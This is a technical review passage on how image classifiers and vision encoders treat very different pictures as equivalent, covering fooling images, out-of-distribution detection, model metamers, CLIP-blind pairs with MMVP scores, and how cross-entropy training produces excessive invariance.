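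The conclusion about volume is weaker than the conclusion about distance. The ten CIFAR-10 classes cannot each fill nearly all of image space, although Salvatore and colleagues write that a 3,060-dimensional manifold does. No image can have a confidence above 0.9 in two classes, so the sets of images above that threshold do not overlap, and on average each class's set takes up at most a tenth of the space. For ImageNet, with 1,000 classes, the average is at most a thousandth.

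A set of images can make up a small fraction of all possible images and still lie close to almost all of them. Suppose a classifier labels a CIFAR-sized image "bright" when its average value is above 0.516. Only about 0.1% of uniform noise images qualify, because the average of so many random values is nearly always close to 0.5. But adding 0.016 to each value, about four brightness steps out of 255, is enough to make a typical noise image qualify. Sampling this set by gradient ascent from noise would give a participation ratio of about 3,060, even though the classifier is never wrong.

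The cat classifier is defective because it accepts pictures that do not look like cats. The experiments show this directly, and also show that such a picture lies a short distance from almost any starting point, whether noise or photograph. They do not establish how much of image space these pictures occupy.

### Rejecting unfamiliar pictures by their confidence

Many systems need to recognise when a picture shows none of their classes, a task called out-of-distribution detection. The simplest method rejects any picture for which the classifier's highest confidence is below a threshold. To test a method, researchers usually set the threshold so that 95% of familiar pictures pass, then measure the false-positive rate, which is the share of unfamiliar pictures that also pass.

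The threshold can be low because networks assign low confidence to some ordinary photographs. In an example from *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023), it was a confidence of 0.38 for both a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. A picture optimised to a confidence of 0.8 or 0.9 would easily exceed that threshold, and so would the blind-spot images of Balasubramanian and colleagues.

Unoptimised noise is much easier to reject, at least for ImageNet networks. Bitterwolf and colleagues tested detectors on simple synthetic pictures. On the three networks with detailed results, a threshold on the classifier's confidence accepted no plain black, white or grey pictures and at most 2.2% of smoothed noise. Two more elaborate detectors, which compare a picture's activations with those of the training data, accepted every black, white and grey picture on two of the three networks.

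Training can lower the confidence on optimised noise too. Hein and colleagues trained networks on a mix of ordinary pictures and smoothed noise, teaching them to give every class equal confidence on the noise. In a second version, they first altered each noise picture to raise the network's confidence as much as possible, changing no pixel value by more than 0.3. The table gives their CIFAR-10 networks' confidence in the top class, averaged over images. The lowest possible value is 0.1.

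| Test pictures | Normal training | Training with noise | Training with optimised noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (familiar) | 0.949 | 0.946 | 0.948 |
| Noise | 0.825 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Optimised noise | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.112 |
| House numbers | 0.800 | 0.327 | 0.263 |
| CIFAR-100 (other objects) | 0.764 | 0.761 | 0.764 |

Only training on optimised noise protected the network against optimised noise, and it did not reduce accuracy. It also made the network much less confident about photographs of house numbers, but not about the unfamiliar objects in CIFAR-100, which look more like the training pictures. High confidence on noise and high confidence on unfamiliar objects therefore seem to be partly separate problems.

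The second problem is still far from solved. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 detectors, including the plain confidence threshold, on EVA02-L, the most accurate of the study's eight main classifiers. The tests used small samples of eleven older test sets. Earlier researchers had checked these samples by hand and removed every picture that contained an ImageNet object. With the best detector for each set, the false-positive rate ranged from 0.5% to 35.7%. The plain threshold was never the best detector. These rates are optimistic, because a user would have to choose a detector before seeing the results.

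Their own, harder test set consists of 655 pictures from ImageNet's validation set in which experts found none of the 1,000 classes. The best of their classifiers and detectors accepted 64.4% of these pictures. Models that match pictures with text did better when they could also choose from a list of similar objects outside ImageNet, but the best still accepted about 51%. When the list contained the correct names of the unfamiliar objects, the best model accepted only 6%, so these models do respond to the relevant differences.

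These rates overstate how insensitive the classifiers are to content. More than half of the pictures show something closely related to their original label, such as a tayra labelled as a weasel, and ImageNet's human checkers had accepted all of them. The results also concern natural photographs, so they do not show how the detectors would perform on images optimised to evade them.

A classifier can be confident about a noise image partly because the softmax divides a total of 1 among the known classes, so its confidence expresses how likely each class is assuming one of them is right. Nguyen and colleagues' leading explanation for fooling images was that a classifier learns the probability of a label given a picture and does not have to learn how probable the picture itself is. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) extends the criticism to the standard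 detectors built on a classifier's features, logits or uncertainty, and argues that they measure something other than whether an input is out of distribution.

Confidence is more useful for judging whether the chosen label is likely to be wrong. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, compared a wide range of scores on convolutional networks and vision transformers trained on four datasets of small images. Simple scores based on the class probabilities were best at catching misclassified images from the training classes. For unfamiliar images, the best score depended on the network and on how much the images differed from the training data.

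## Different images with the same internal representation

The path from goose to terrier has to keep the network's confidence high for only one class. A stricter test holds constant all 1,000 logits or the whole embedding, which is the list of numbers a network produces to summarize a picture.

As the dimension count suggests, many pictures share the same 1,000 logits. The open question is what they look like.

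### Swapping the logits of two images

*Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* could answer this directly because its network also runs backwards. The network, a fully invertible RevNet, turns a picture of d numbers into exactly d numbers. A typical layer splits its input into two parts, a and b, keeps a, and replaces b with b + m(a), where m can be any small network. Computing m(a) again and subtracting it undoes this step. An ordinary network would shrink the picture by averaging neighbouring values, but this one keeps them all by moving them into separate channels.

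Of the d numbers at the end, 1,000 are the logits. The classifier ignores the others, which the researchers call nuisance variables. To build a new picture, they take the logits z_s of one image and the nuisance variables z_n of another, and run the network backwards:

x = F⁻¹(z_s of the goose, z_n of the terrier)

They call this metameric sampling. In the study of colour, metamers are lights with different spectra that look the same.

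Suppose a picture has only two numbers, and the network computes one logit and one nuisance variable:

z_s = x₁ − x₂², z_n = x₂

The inverse of this mapping is x₂ = z_n and x₁ = z_s + z_n². Suppose the goose image is (0.8, 0.8) and the terrier image is (0.1, 0.2). The goose's logit is z_s = 0.8 − 0.8² = 0.16, and the terrier's nuisance variable is z_n = 0.2. Combining them gives x₂ = 0.2 and x₁ = 0.16 + 0.2² = 0.2. The new image, (0.2, 0.2), is close to the terrier but has exactly the goose's logit.

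A different invertible network gives the opposite result for the same two pictures. With z_s = x₁ + x₂ and z_n = x₁ − x₂, combining the goose's logit (1.6) with the terrier's nuisance variable (−0.1) gives the picture (0.75, 0.85), which looks like the goose. This network's logit captures most of the visible difference between the two animals, whereas the first network's logit captures very little.

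As in the first example, the ImageNet network's combined pictures showed the content of the image that had supplied the nuisance variables, sometimes with coloured artefacts, but their scores for all 1,000 classes were identical to those of the other image. The network was a reasonably good classifier. Its top choice was wrong for 29.5% of validation images, compared with 30.4% for ResNet-18 and 24.7% for ResNet-50.

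Jacobsen and colleagues also tried the swap on handwritten digits, where there are only ten logits. With ordinary training, they could again turn almost any digit into any other without changing the logits. When they trained the same architecture with a different loss function, the swap changed only the digit's style. So ten numbers can be enough to determine which digit appears, depending on how the network is trained. This suggests that having only 1,000 logits among 150,528 numbers does not by itself prevent the logits from controlling what a picture shows.

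The ordinarily trained digit network retained the information it did not use for classification. A second classifier, trained only on the nuisance variables, misclassified 0.34% of test digits, compared with 0.39% for the network itself.

The researchers also ran a test that needs no judgement about appearance. They trained an invertible network on the two-spheres task in 100 dimensions, with radii 1 and 10, and it classified all 100,000 held-out points correctly. They looked at the plane through a data point and a combined point made by metameric sampling. In that plane, a point could move from the inner sphere to the outer one, ten times as far from the centre, without changing the prediction. Because the network had seen 500,000 training points, they attribute the failure to excessive invariance and not to a lack of data.

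A classifier trained on the nuisance variables did not fail in the same plane. This is limited evidence that such training makes a classifier more robust, because the researchers had constructed the plane to defeat the first classifier. The second could fail in other planes.

### Matching activations by gradient descent

Ordinary networks cannot be run backwards, but gradient descent can search for an image that produces the required activations. Jacobsen and colleagues did this with a ResNet-152. In the running example, their method would start from the terrier photograph and take 3,000 steps to reduce the mean squared difference between its 1,000 logits and the goose's, with no limit on how far the image may change. The images they produced again had one image's content and approximately the other's logits.

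The method comes from Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, who applied it to the activations of a chosen layer and limited the change. If φ(x) stands for the activations that a picture x produces in that layer, the search is to

minimise ‖φ(x) − φ(goose)‖² while no value of x differs from the terrier's by more than 10/255.

At this limit the change is hardly visible. The search, which did not use labels, reduced the distance between the two pictures' activations in CaffeNet's 4,096-unit last hidden layer by about 88% on average. The remaining distance was much smaller than the usual distance between a photograph and its nearest neighbour in the same class. In a test on 100 pairs, the network assigned 95 of the altered pictures to the class of the image whose activations they were altered to match, and none to their original class.

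Matching was harder in early layers. At CaffeNet's second convolutional layer, about 66% of the distance remained under the same limit. Some handwritten digits and low-resolution pictures were also hard to match because they needed changes so large that traces of the other image became visible.

Sabour and colleagues repeated the search on untrained versions of CaffeNet to see how much of this comes from training. With random orthogonal weights, about 12% of the distance remained in the last hidden layer, the same as in the trained network. With ordinary random weights, 26% remained. A close match between two sets of activations is therefore poor evidence of a learned defect, since the architecture alone can make it possible.

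Even when two images have matching internal representations, the classifier may respond differently to the images on the line between them. Balasubramanian and colleagues found that confidence typically collapsed along this line for two ordinary attacks, one of which was feature matching.

### Matching the embeddings of vision transformers

Salman, Shams and Liu (2024), in *Intriguing Equivalence Structures of the Embedding Space of Vision Transformers*, extended the method to transformers. They mainly studied the image encoder of ImageBind, a model that maps pictures, text and other kinds of data into a shared embedding space. The encoder reduces the 150,528 numbers that represent a picture to an embedding of 1,024 numbers.

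The search did not limit how much an image could change, but the altered pictures looked identical to the originals. Depending on the step size, a match took between about 3,000 and 25,000 steps. After matching, ImageBind classified pictures of cats as a dog, a tiger, a racing car, a panda and a zebra, although the search had used only the embeddings. The procedure also worked when it started from random noise, and on five other families of vision transformer.

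Salman and colleagues explain their results partly by counting dimensions. An image can change in at least 149,504 independent directions without changing its embedding to first order. They describe these directions as large subspaces where very different images share a representation.

Their own measurements suggest that the matched pictures arise instead from the encoder's over-sensitivity, which lets the search replace a picture's embedding by adding an invisible pattern. Along the path of the search, the embedding changed about 10,000 times as fast as in the insensitive directions and about 100 times as fast as in random directions. The unaltered photographs had clearly different embeddings, so the experiment does not show that the encoder ignores the difference between a cat and a dog.

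### Exact and approximate matches

In the invertible network, the match is exact apart from rounding. But running the network backwards can produce pixel values outside the valid range, and clipping them to that range would change the logits slightly.

Gradient descent matches the representation only approximately, and the effect of the remaining error depends on the layers that follow. When the logits are matched, only the softmax follows, so an error of at most ε in each logit changes the odds p/(1 − p) of any class by a factor of at most exp(2ε). For ε = 0.1 this factor is 1.22, which can lower a confidence of 0.997 only to about 0.996.

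Salman and colleagues write that images with matched embeddings will appear the same to any classifier built on those embeddings. This is certain if the embeddings match exactly, but if they match only approximately, it holds only if the classifier does not respond strongly to the remaining difference. An embedding may feed another large network, which could amplify even a small difference.

Sabour and colleagues limited the size of the change to the terrier photograph in advance, which guarantees that the result still shows a terrier. Without a limit, someone has to look at the picture to check. But in all these experiments, the terrier photograph has to be altered before its internal representation matches the goose's.

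### Unaltered photographs that CLIP embeds alike

In *Eyes Wide Shut?*, Tong, Liu and colleagues (2024) looked for different, unaltered photographs with matching internal representations. They studied CLIP, whose image encoder many multimodal models use to turn pictures into input for a language model. For comparison, they used DINOv2, an encoder trained only on pictures, which tends to keep more visual detail.

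"Eyes Wide Shut?" compares image embeddings, the lists of numbers a network uses to represent images, by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. From ImageNet and another large collection, it selects pairs of images with a similarity above 0.95 in CLIP and below 0.6 in DINOv2, and calls them CLIP-blind pairs. In one pair, a dog rests its head on a carpet in one photograph and on a bare floor in the other, and the similarity is 0.95 in CLIP and 0.58 in DINOv2.

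Other groups have found such pairs using slightly different criteria. *Visual Hallucinations of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2024) required a CLIP similarity of at least 0.9 and a DINOv2 similarity of at most 0.55. *Difficult Task Yes but Simple Task No* (2024) used pairs with a CLIP similarity between 0.96 and 0.99 and relied on people to spot the differences.

These pairs provide evidence that optimised images cannot, mainly because nobody has added a pattern that could cancel the effect of the visible change. If the embeddings are close, the encoder has responded weakly to the change itself, in photographs of the kind it was built to handle. The search for pairs is also far more limited. Gradient descent can adjust 150,528 values and can produce matches even in untrained networks, whereas a million photographs offer only about 500 billion possible pairs, equivalent to 39 yes-or-no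 decisions.

The differences are smaller, though. A dog on a carpet and a dog on a floor are both dogs, so a classifier that only names objects should treat them alike. The encoder is under-sensitive only for tasks where the floor matters, such as answering questions about a picture. The match is also looser than in the earlier experiments, since a cosine of 0.95 corresponds to an angle of about 18 degrees. Because the researchers searched for the most similar pairs, we cannot infer from their results how common such pairs are.

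### How people and models answered questions about the pairs

Tong and colleagues wrote questions about 150 of these pairs and called the test MMVP. Each question has two possible answers, and the right one differs between the two photographs. A model scores only if it answers correctly for both, so random guessing gives 25%. A model that gives the same answer twice gets nothing, which is how some models scored well below chance. The scores date from late 2023:

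| Model | Pairs answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | 40.7% |
| GPT-4V | 38.7% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 24.7% |
| Bard | 19.0% |
| Bing Chat | 17.3% |
| InstructBLIP | 16.7% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 12.7% |
| LLaVA | 6.0% |

Four volunteers answered 95.7% of the questions correctly on average. This figure counts single questions, so it is not directly comparable with the table. But even if every mistake fell in a different pair, they would have got about 91% of the pairs right.

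The researchers also tested CLIP models directly, on 135 pairs of photographs with a caption for each photograph. To succeed on a pair, a model had to match both captions to the right photographs. OpenAI's two CLIP models succeeded on 19.3% and 20.0% of the pairs, and the best of the ten models tested succeeded on 39.3%. The largest model, with five billion parameters, reached 33.3%, so size alone had not solved the problem.

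### Where the missing detail is

Tong and colleagues concluded that CLIP's encoder doesn't capture these details and passes this weakness on to the models built on it. Li, Koh and Du (2024), in *Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP*, dispute that the encoder misses the details. The encoder they studied outputs one list of numbers that summarizes the whole picture and 576 others, one per patch. CLIP compares only the summaries, and Tong and colleagues had measured those. LLaVA-1.5 passes the patch outputs to its language model.

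Li and colleagues converted MMVP to a caption-matching test and compared CLIP with three multimodal models that use the same frozen encoder. CLIP matched 14.0% of the pairs correctly, LLaVA-1.5 matched 36.0%, and the best of the three matched 50.0%. The language model receives only the encoder's output from the picture, so the patch outputs must contain details that CLIP's comparison misses.

A second test used photographs that differ only in how two objects are arranged, such as a mug to the left or right of a plate. On one set of left-right pairs, CLIP scored 1.9% and LLaVA-1.5 scored 93.2%. When the researchers retrained LLaVA-1.5 with only the summary as input, it scored 8.7%, while a version retrained in the same way with the patch outputs scored 68.9%.

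This is strong evidence that much of the under-sensitivity lies in the summary, but it doesn't show whether the patch outputs contain everything. When Tong and colleagues added DINOv2's outputs to LLaVA-1.5, its MMVP score rose from 24.7% to 28.0%, or 31.3% at a higher resolution. DINOv2 may have supplied details that CLIP had lost. However, Li and colleagues gained about six percentage points without a new encoder, by making the language model rely more on the picture when it chose its words.

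### Multimodal models in 2025 and 2026

The original CLIP models remain a common starting point for improvements. *un²CLIP* (2025) modifies CLIP to keep more visual detail and checks the result by generating pictures from the embeddings. Details missing from a generated picture help explain why CLIP matched the wrong caption. *Rethinking Contrastive Loss in CLIP Post-training* (2026) retested two of OpenAI's CLIP models on the 135 captioned pairs, and they scored 12.6% and 17.8%. It also warns against reading much into results for single categories such as orientation or counting, because each has only 15 pairs, so a single pair changes the score by 6.7 percentage points.

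Multimodal models have improved a great deal on visual questions since 2023, so the scores from that year do not reflect how current models perform. *Blind-Spots-Bench* (2026) tests known weaknesses of these models, but its tasks do not come from CLIP-blind pairs. In one broad category, the score rose from 42.4% for GPT-5 to 55.8% for GPT-5.5, and from 35.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 66.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In two others, the newer model of each family scored between 81% and 85%. The benchmark grades only final answers, so it cannot separate errors in the image encoder from errors in the reasoning that follows.

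## Whether people and other networks recognise what a model treats as the same

Researchers who gave one image the internal representation of another mostly judged by eye what the resulting image showed. Feather and colleagues instead asked 270 volunteers to name the object in pictures they call model metamers, which produce nearly the same activations as a photograph at one stage of a network. If the network is insensitive only to differences that people are also insensitive to, people should give a metamer the same name as its photograph. If they can't, the network is insensitive to differences that affect human recognition.

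Failing the test counts against a network as a model of human vision, but passing it doesn't show that the model is good. A network that copies its input unchanged would explain nothing about vision, yet it would pass because its only metamer of a photograph is the photograph itself.

The researchers asked for a name, not a same-or-different judgement, because people can use any visible difference to tell two pictures apart. A network trained only to name objects may reasonably ignore the colour of a car, but a same-or-different test would count that as an error.

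### Building metamers from noise

The search starts from faint grey noise, with pixel values that average 0.5 and have a standard deviation of 0.05. Let A be the activations that the photograph produces at the chosen stage, and A′ those of the current picture. Gradient descent changes the picture to reduce

‖A − A′‖ / ‖A‖

over 24,000 steps. Each step can have an ℓ2 length of at most 1 at first, and this limit halves every 3,000 steps. The limits add up to almost 6,000, and two valid ImageNet-sized pictures are never more than 388 apart, so the search has room to go anywhere.

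The starting noise leaves many ReLU outputs at 0, where the gradient is also 0 and can't guide the search. When matching the output of a ReLU, the researchers therefore replaced that ReLU's gradient with 1 everywhere.

Since such matches are only approximate, each metamer had to pass two checks. On three measures of similarity, its activations had to be much closer to the photograph's than the activations of a million random image pairs were to each other. The network also had to put the metamer and the photograph in the same category, out of 16. In networks with skip connections, the researchers matched activations only at stages where all branches come together, so that every later stage would match as well.

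### What people could name

The 400 photographs came from ImageNet, 25 for each of 16 everyday categories such as bear, bicycle and knife. Participants saw a photograph or a metamer for 300 milliseconds, then a noise pattern for another 300 milliseconds, and clicked on one of 16 icons. Random guessing would be correct 6.25% of the time. In an earlier laboratory version, people named 88.8% of unaltered photographs correctly, and the online participants did at least about as well. Each participant saw only one version of each photograph, so nobody could recognise a metamer because they had already seen the original.

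Feather and colleagues tested five networks trained on ImageNet and five pretrained on larger datasets. For all ten, people recognised metamers less often the later the stage they came from, and accuracy ended near chance. Many of the late-stage metamers look like noise. People's mistakes on them had no detectable pattern, which suggests that the pictures did not look even slightly like some other object.

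People could also rarely name the late-stage metamers of four self-supervised networks, which learn without class labels to give similar outputs to different crops of the same picture. Training networks on restyled pictures, which makes them rely more on shape and less on texture, did not make their metamers easier to recognise.

Adversarial training made metamers more recognisable in every version tested, while training with random perturbations of the same size did not. Late-stage metamers were still less recognisable than ordinary photographs. The scores also overstate how recognisable these metamers are, because people choosing among 16 options can often pick the right one for a badly distorted picture.

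Resistance to attack does not seem to explain how recognisable a network's metamers are. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the rank correlation between resistance and recognisability was only 0.31 and not statistically significant. Feather and colleagues compared two variants of AlexNet. One smooths its signals before reducing their resolution, which prevents a distortion called aliasing. The other starts with a fixed model of the brain's primary visual cortex and adds noise during training. The two resist attacks about equally well, but people recognised the first one's metamers far more often, mainly those from intermediate stages.

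The method also works outside vision. People could not understand late-stage metamers from two speech-recognition networks. *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports extreme invariance in networks that process graphs.

### Recognition by other networks

Feather and colleagues also tested each network's metamers on the other networks. ResNet-50 classified its own late-stage metamers correctly, but the other networks generally did not. Across 219 stages of the visual networks, the metamers that other networks recognised were largely the ones people recognised.

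Networks often fail to recognise each other's metamers, which they would recognise if they shared the same non-human invariances. Much of the mismatch with people is therefore specific to each trained network. *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* (2022) supports this with a related test, which finds image changes that barely affect one network's activations and measures how much they affect another's. Networks usually shared fewer invariances in later layers, but adversarial training raised the overlap there.

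Individual people might also have invariances of their own. Nobody can check, because computing a person's metamers would require access to the whole brain, which is impossible. Feather and colleagues doubt that such individual invariances are unavoidable, since adversarial training and the anti-aliasing change both reduced them in networks.

### Unrecognisable pictures and pictures of something else

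An unrecognisable metamer of a goose shows only that an image can produce a goose's activations in the network without a visible goose. The metamer looks like noise and belongs to none of the classes, so it does not show that the network would misclassify a clearly visible terrier. A terrier photograph altered to have a goose's activations does show this, because the correct class is still obvious and the network gets it wrong.

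The terrier experiment starts from a terrier, so it shows that at least one terrier picture has the goose's activations, but little about which other pictures do. The search from noise has no target object, so a goose would have to appear if only pictures of geese could produce those activations.

However, starting the search from noise does favour results that look like noise. Nanda, Majumdar and colleagues (2021) ran a similar search in *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?* and asked people whether the result looked more like the target photograph or the starting noise. People chose the photograph only 5% of the time for a standard ResNet-50, and never for two other standard networks. Guessing would give 50%, so people could clearly see that the pictures still resembled the noise. For adversarially trained versions of the same three networks, people chose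 the photograph between 93% and 99.5% of the time.

In standard networks, the two experiments may therefore reveal the same weakness. A faint pattern added to a terrier image or to noise is enough to produce the goose's activations, so this is over-sensitivity at least as much as under-sensitivity.

The tests can still give different results. Photographs altered to match another picture's activations fooled both AlexNet variants less easily than the ordinary AlexNet, but only one variant had much more recognisable metamers.

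### Stretch-and-Squeeze

*Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (Tausani, Muratore and colleagues, 2025) introduces Stretch-and-Squeeze, a method that tries to move a picture as far as possible from a reference picture while keeping the response of one unit, such as the logit for "cup", the same. Metamer searches do not try to find out how far a picture can change.

Let x* be the reference, aₖ(x) the activations of a chosen layer k, and u(x) the response of the target unit. The method looks for pictures x that

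maximise ‖aₖ(x) − aₖ(x*)‖ and minimise |u(x) − u(x*)|.

Layer k can be the pixels themselves, a middle layer or a late one.

The two goals conflict, so the method ranks candidates without combining the goals into a single score. Suppose candidate A is at a distance of 250 from the reference and changes the unit's response by 3, B is at 200 and changes it by 1, and C is at 190 and changes it by 2. C is closer to the reference than B and changes the response more, so it ranks lower. A is farther from the reference than B but also changes the response more, and the method ranks B first because it gives priority to the smaller change in response.

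An image generator, a network trained on natural images, produces each candidate picture from a list of 4,096 numbers. An evolutionary algorithm tests 50 lists at a time and uses the best 30% to choose the next 50, for up to 500 rounds. The algorithm needs the units' responses but no gradients, so neuroscientists could in principle use it on recordings from a living brain.

The target unit's response stays only roughly the same. In a validation test on 77 class units of an adversarially trained ResNet-50, it fell by 34% on average. The reference pictures in that test were synthetic images optimised to excite the unit as strongly as possible, so the response was usually still high after this drop. Most of the pictures in these experiments produced responses in the top 0.1% of those to natural images.

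Keeping one logit fixed also lets the other 999 vary, so the confidence and even the label can change. This condition is much looser than the one for metamers.

How the image changes depends on which layer the method stretches. Stretching the pixels mainly changed brightness and contrast, stretching a middle layer changed texture and colour, and stretching a late layer tended to change the viewpoint or the number of objects.

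### Opposite effects of depth

Tausani and colleagues then used photographs from 12 ImageNet classes as references. They made pictures with a standard ResNet-50 and an adversarially trained one, stretching either the pixels, a middle layer or a late layer. Twenty-five online participants saw each picture for 50 milliseconds, followed by a short blank and a noise pattern, and chose one of the 12 classes.

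People recognised the adversarially trained network's pictures more often overall than the standard network's, but the gap was narrowest for pictures made by stretching the late layer. For the adversarially trained network, recognition was best when the method stretched the pixels and worst when it stretched the late layer. For the standard network, the late-layer pictures were the easiest to recognise, and recognition did not differ significantly between the other two kinds.

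The researchers also made metamers of the same 120 photographs and showed both kinds of picture to other networks. The table gives the average accuracy of six adversarially trained networks, whose answers tracked people's more consistently than those of standard networks. Chance accuracy is 8.3%.

| Pictures | Generating network | Pixels | Middle layer | Late layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metamers | ResNet-50, standard | 98.9% | 88.3% | 12.1% |
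| Metamers | ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 98.9% | 98.5% | 99.0% |
| Stretch-and-Squeeze | ResNet-50, standard | 22.4% | 25.6% | 63.6% |
| Stretch-and-Squeeze | ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 93.6% | 85.7% | 88.8% |

For the standard network, accuracy falls with depth for metamers and rises with depth for Stretch-and-Squeeze. These trends are compatible because the two methods use the layer in opposite ways. A metamer matches the photograph at that layer, while a Stretch-and-Squeeze picture differs from it there as much as possible. At the pixel level, for example, a metamer is almost a copy of the photograph, while a stretched picture is about twice as far from it as another photograph of the same class typically is.

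The 12.1% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the search barely brought the standard network's metamers closer to their photographs. At the late layer, their average distance from the photographs was still 357, compared with 385 between two photographs of the same class. For the adversarially trained network, the distance was only 8.

The late layer also has 25,088 units, which places it inside one of ResNet-50's residual blocks. A skip connection bypasses it there, so even a perfect match at that layer would not guarantee the same output. Feather and colleagues avoided both problems by checking each match and using only stages where the branches meet, so their experiment is the better evidence that late-stage metamers of standard networks are unrecognisable.

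Two other convolutional networks showed trends similar to ResNet-50's when other networks judged the pictures. But the reversal with Stretch-and-Squeeze depends on how the network was made robust. The robust ResNet-50 had trained on perturbations with limited ℓ2 size. For a version trained with an ℓ∞ limit, recognition by other ℓ∞-trained networks stayed high or rose with depth. For two vision transformers, as for the standard ResNet-50, the pixel-stretched pictures were the hardest to recognise. No people took part in these additional tests.

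### Metamers shared by several networks

If the quirks of individual networks make metamers unrecognisable, a picture that matches a photograph in several networks at once should be easier to recognise. Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* by switching to a different network every ten steps of the search for a matching picture. They mostly used sets of three or four networks and matched layers at 20%, 50% and 80% of each network's depth. About 25 other networks then classified the pictures.

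On average, these networks assigned the expected class to 47.7% of early-stage, 54.7% of middle-stage and 41.9% of late-stage metamers. In most earlier experiments, the late-stage figure was below 20%. Sets of convolutional networks did well at the late stage with or without adversarial training. Sets of adversarially trained transformers produced natural-looking pictures that other networks often misclassified. Sets of standard transformers produced pictures that were neither natural-looking nor recognisable.

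Matching several networks also imposes more conditions on the picture, which could exclude many unrecognisable pictures even if the networks shared no invariances. In a further experiment, recognition of middle-stage metamers averaged 75.1% across 100 random sets of 2 to 10 networks. Including an untrained ResNet-50 changed the average by 0.3 percentage points, a normally trained one by 0.8 and an adversarially trained one by 3.8. All three add the same number of conditions, so the number alone does not explain why the adversarially trained network had a larger effect. But the effects are small, and each network appeared in only 15 to 21 sets.

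Lukas and colleagues call the convolutional networks' metamers more human-like, but they did not test people. Feather and colleagues found that recognition by other networks is usually a good substitute for testing people. The adversarially trained transformers may be an exception, because their metamers look natural but still confuse other networks.

### How the search shapes the result

Nanda and colleagues showed how much can depend on what the search rewards. They added a term to the loss:

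‖A − A′‖ / ‖A‖ + λR(x)

The first version sets R = 0, so the search only matches activations. The second penalises fine-grained variation to make pictures look more natural. The third uses the negative of the LPIPS distance from the photograph, which rewards pictures that look different from it.

With the second version, a standard network's pictures took on some of the photograph's colours and patterns. With the third, even adversarially trained networks produced pictures that looked nothing like the photograph, and nearly all networks scored close to zero on agreement with human perception. Nanda and colleagues argue that such differences explain why earlier studies disagreed about whether late layers have human-like invariances. They recommend comparing networks with the version that has no extra term.

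Feather and colleagues also found that a smoothness penalty made metamers from a standard AlexNet more recognisable, but less so than adversarial training did, and it tended to worsen the match. The generator in Stretch-and-Squeeze is biased even more strongly towards natural-looking pictures. Its pictures from the standard network lack the fine patterns that usually appear when researchers optimise images for such networks. The generator may be unable to produce the pictures that people would fail to recognise, so recognition of 63.6% at the late layer does not mean that the standard network's invariances are close to human ones.

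The starting point mattered less in Nanda and colleagues' tests, where different starting images gave similar scores. Their standard starting image was random noise, though, so this may not hold for searches that start from a photograph of another class. Feather and colleagues found that different optimiser settings changed how metamers looked, but people still recognised few of them. Stretch-and-Squeeze cannot isolate the optimiser's effect, because it also changes the objective and the range of possible pictures.

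### Which findings hold across methods

People fail to recognise many of the pictures that metamer generation and Stretch-and-Squeeze find for a standard network, even though the network treats them as equivalent to a photograph. Other networks often fail on the same pictures. With both methods, the pictures found for adversarially trained networks are easier to recognise, and an ordinary search usually finds recognisable ones. This advantage nearly disappears when the search deliberately avoids pictures that resemble the photograph, so these networks also treat some unrecognisable pictures as equivalent to it.

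Studies agree much less about which layers differ most from human vision. Metamer results suggest the late stages, while Stretch-and-Squeeze finds opposite trends for different networks. *MAME* (Kamao, Ono and colleagues, 2025) starts from a photograph, changes statistics of an adversarially trained ResNet-50's activations, and adjusts the size of the change according to whether a participant can tell the new picture from the original. People were less sensitive to changes based on early layers than to changes based on late ones, which the researchers interpret as a worse match between the network and human vision in the early layers.

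This does not refute the metamer results, because seeing a difference between two pictures is a different task from naming what they show. In *Generating metamers of human scene understanding* (2026), people also judged whether pictures were the same. For pictures generated from the places a viewer had looked at, people answered "same" more often when the activations were more similar, whether in early, middle or late layers.

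## How training lets a network ignore relevant content

Jacobsen and colleagues could turn an image of one digit into another without changing the network's logits. They could no longer do this after changing only the loss function, so the standard loss must be at least part of the cause of the network's insensitivity.

### What cross-entropy leaves open

Training lowers the average cross-entropy loss, −log p, where p is the confidence in the correct label. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* connects this to mutual information, which measures in bits how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If y is the label and z_s stands for the logits, then

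I(y; z_s) ≥ H(y) − average loss

where H(y) is the uncertainty about the label before anyone has looked at the picture. For ten equally common digits, H(y) is log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits. Once the average loss is down to 0.02 bits, the logits carry at least 3.30 bits of information about the digit, and at most 0.02 bits remain to be gained. Nothing in the formula depends on which part of the picture supplied the information.

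The invertible network turns a picture x into the logits and the nuisance variables z_n without losing anything, so

I(y; x) = I(y; z_s) + I(y; z_n | z_s)

The image's information about the label equals the logits' information about it plus whatever the nuisance variables add once the logits are known. Training increases the logits' information. When that reaches the total, the nuisance variables add nothing further, and more training cannot increase it.

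The nuisance variables can carry information about the label even when I(y; z_n | z_s) = 0. Suppose a picture consists of two numbers, one for the background and one for the animal, and both are 1 in goose pictures and −1 in terrier pictures. The two classes are equally common, so the label contains one bit of information. If the network's logit z_s is the background and its nuisance variable z_n is the animal, then I(y; z_s) = 1 and I(y; z_n | z_s) = 0, because the animal adds no information once the background is known. The animal alone also determines the label, so I(y; z_n) = 1. This network classifies every training picture correctly, but replacing the goose with a terrier against the same background does not change its output.

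A network can also fail to learn relevant cues because the gradient shrinks as the confidence approaches 1. Once one cue has raised the confidence from 0.5 to 0.999, the image's gradient on the weights for every other cue is 500 times smaller. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation. In its example, every member of a class has one feature and only some members have another. Either feature would identify the class, but the trained network does not give high confidence to an input with only the rarer one.

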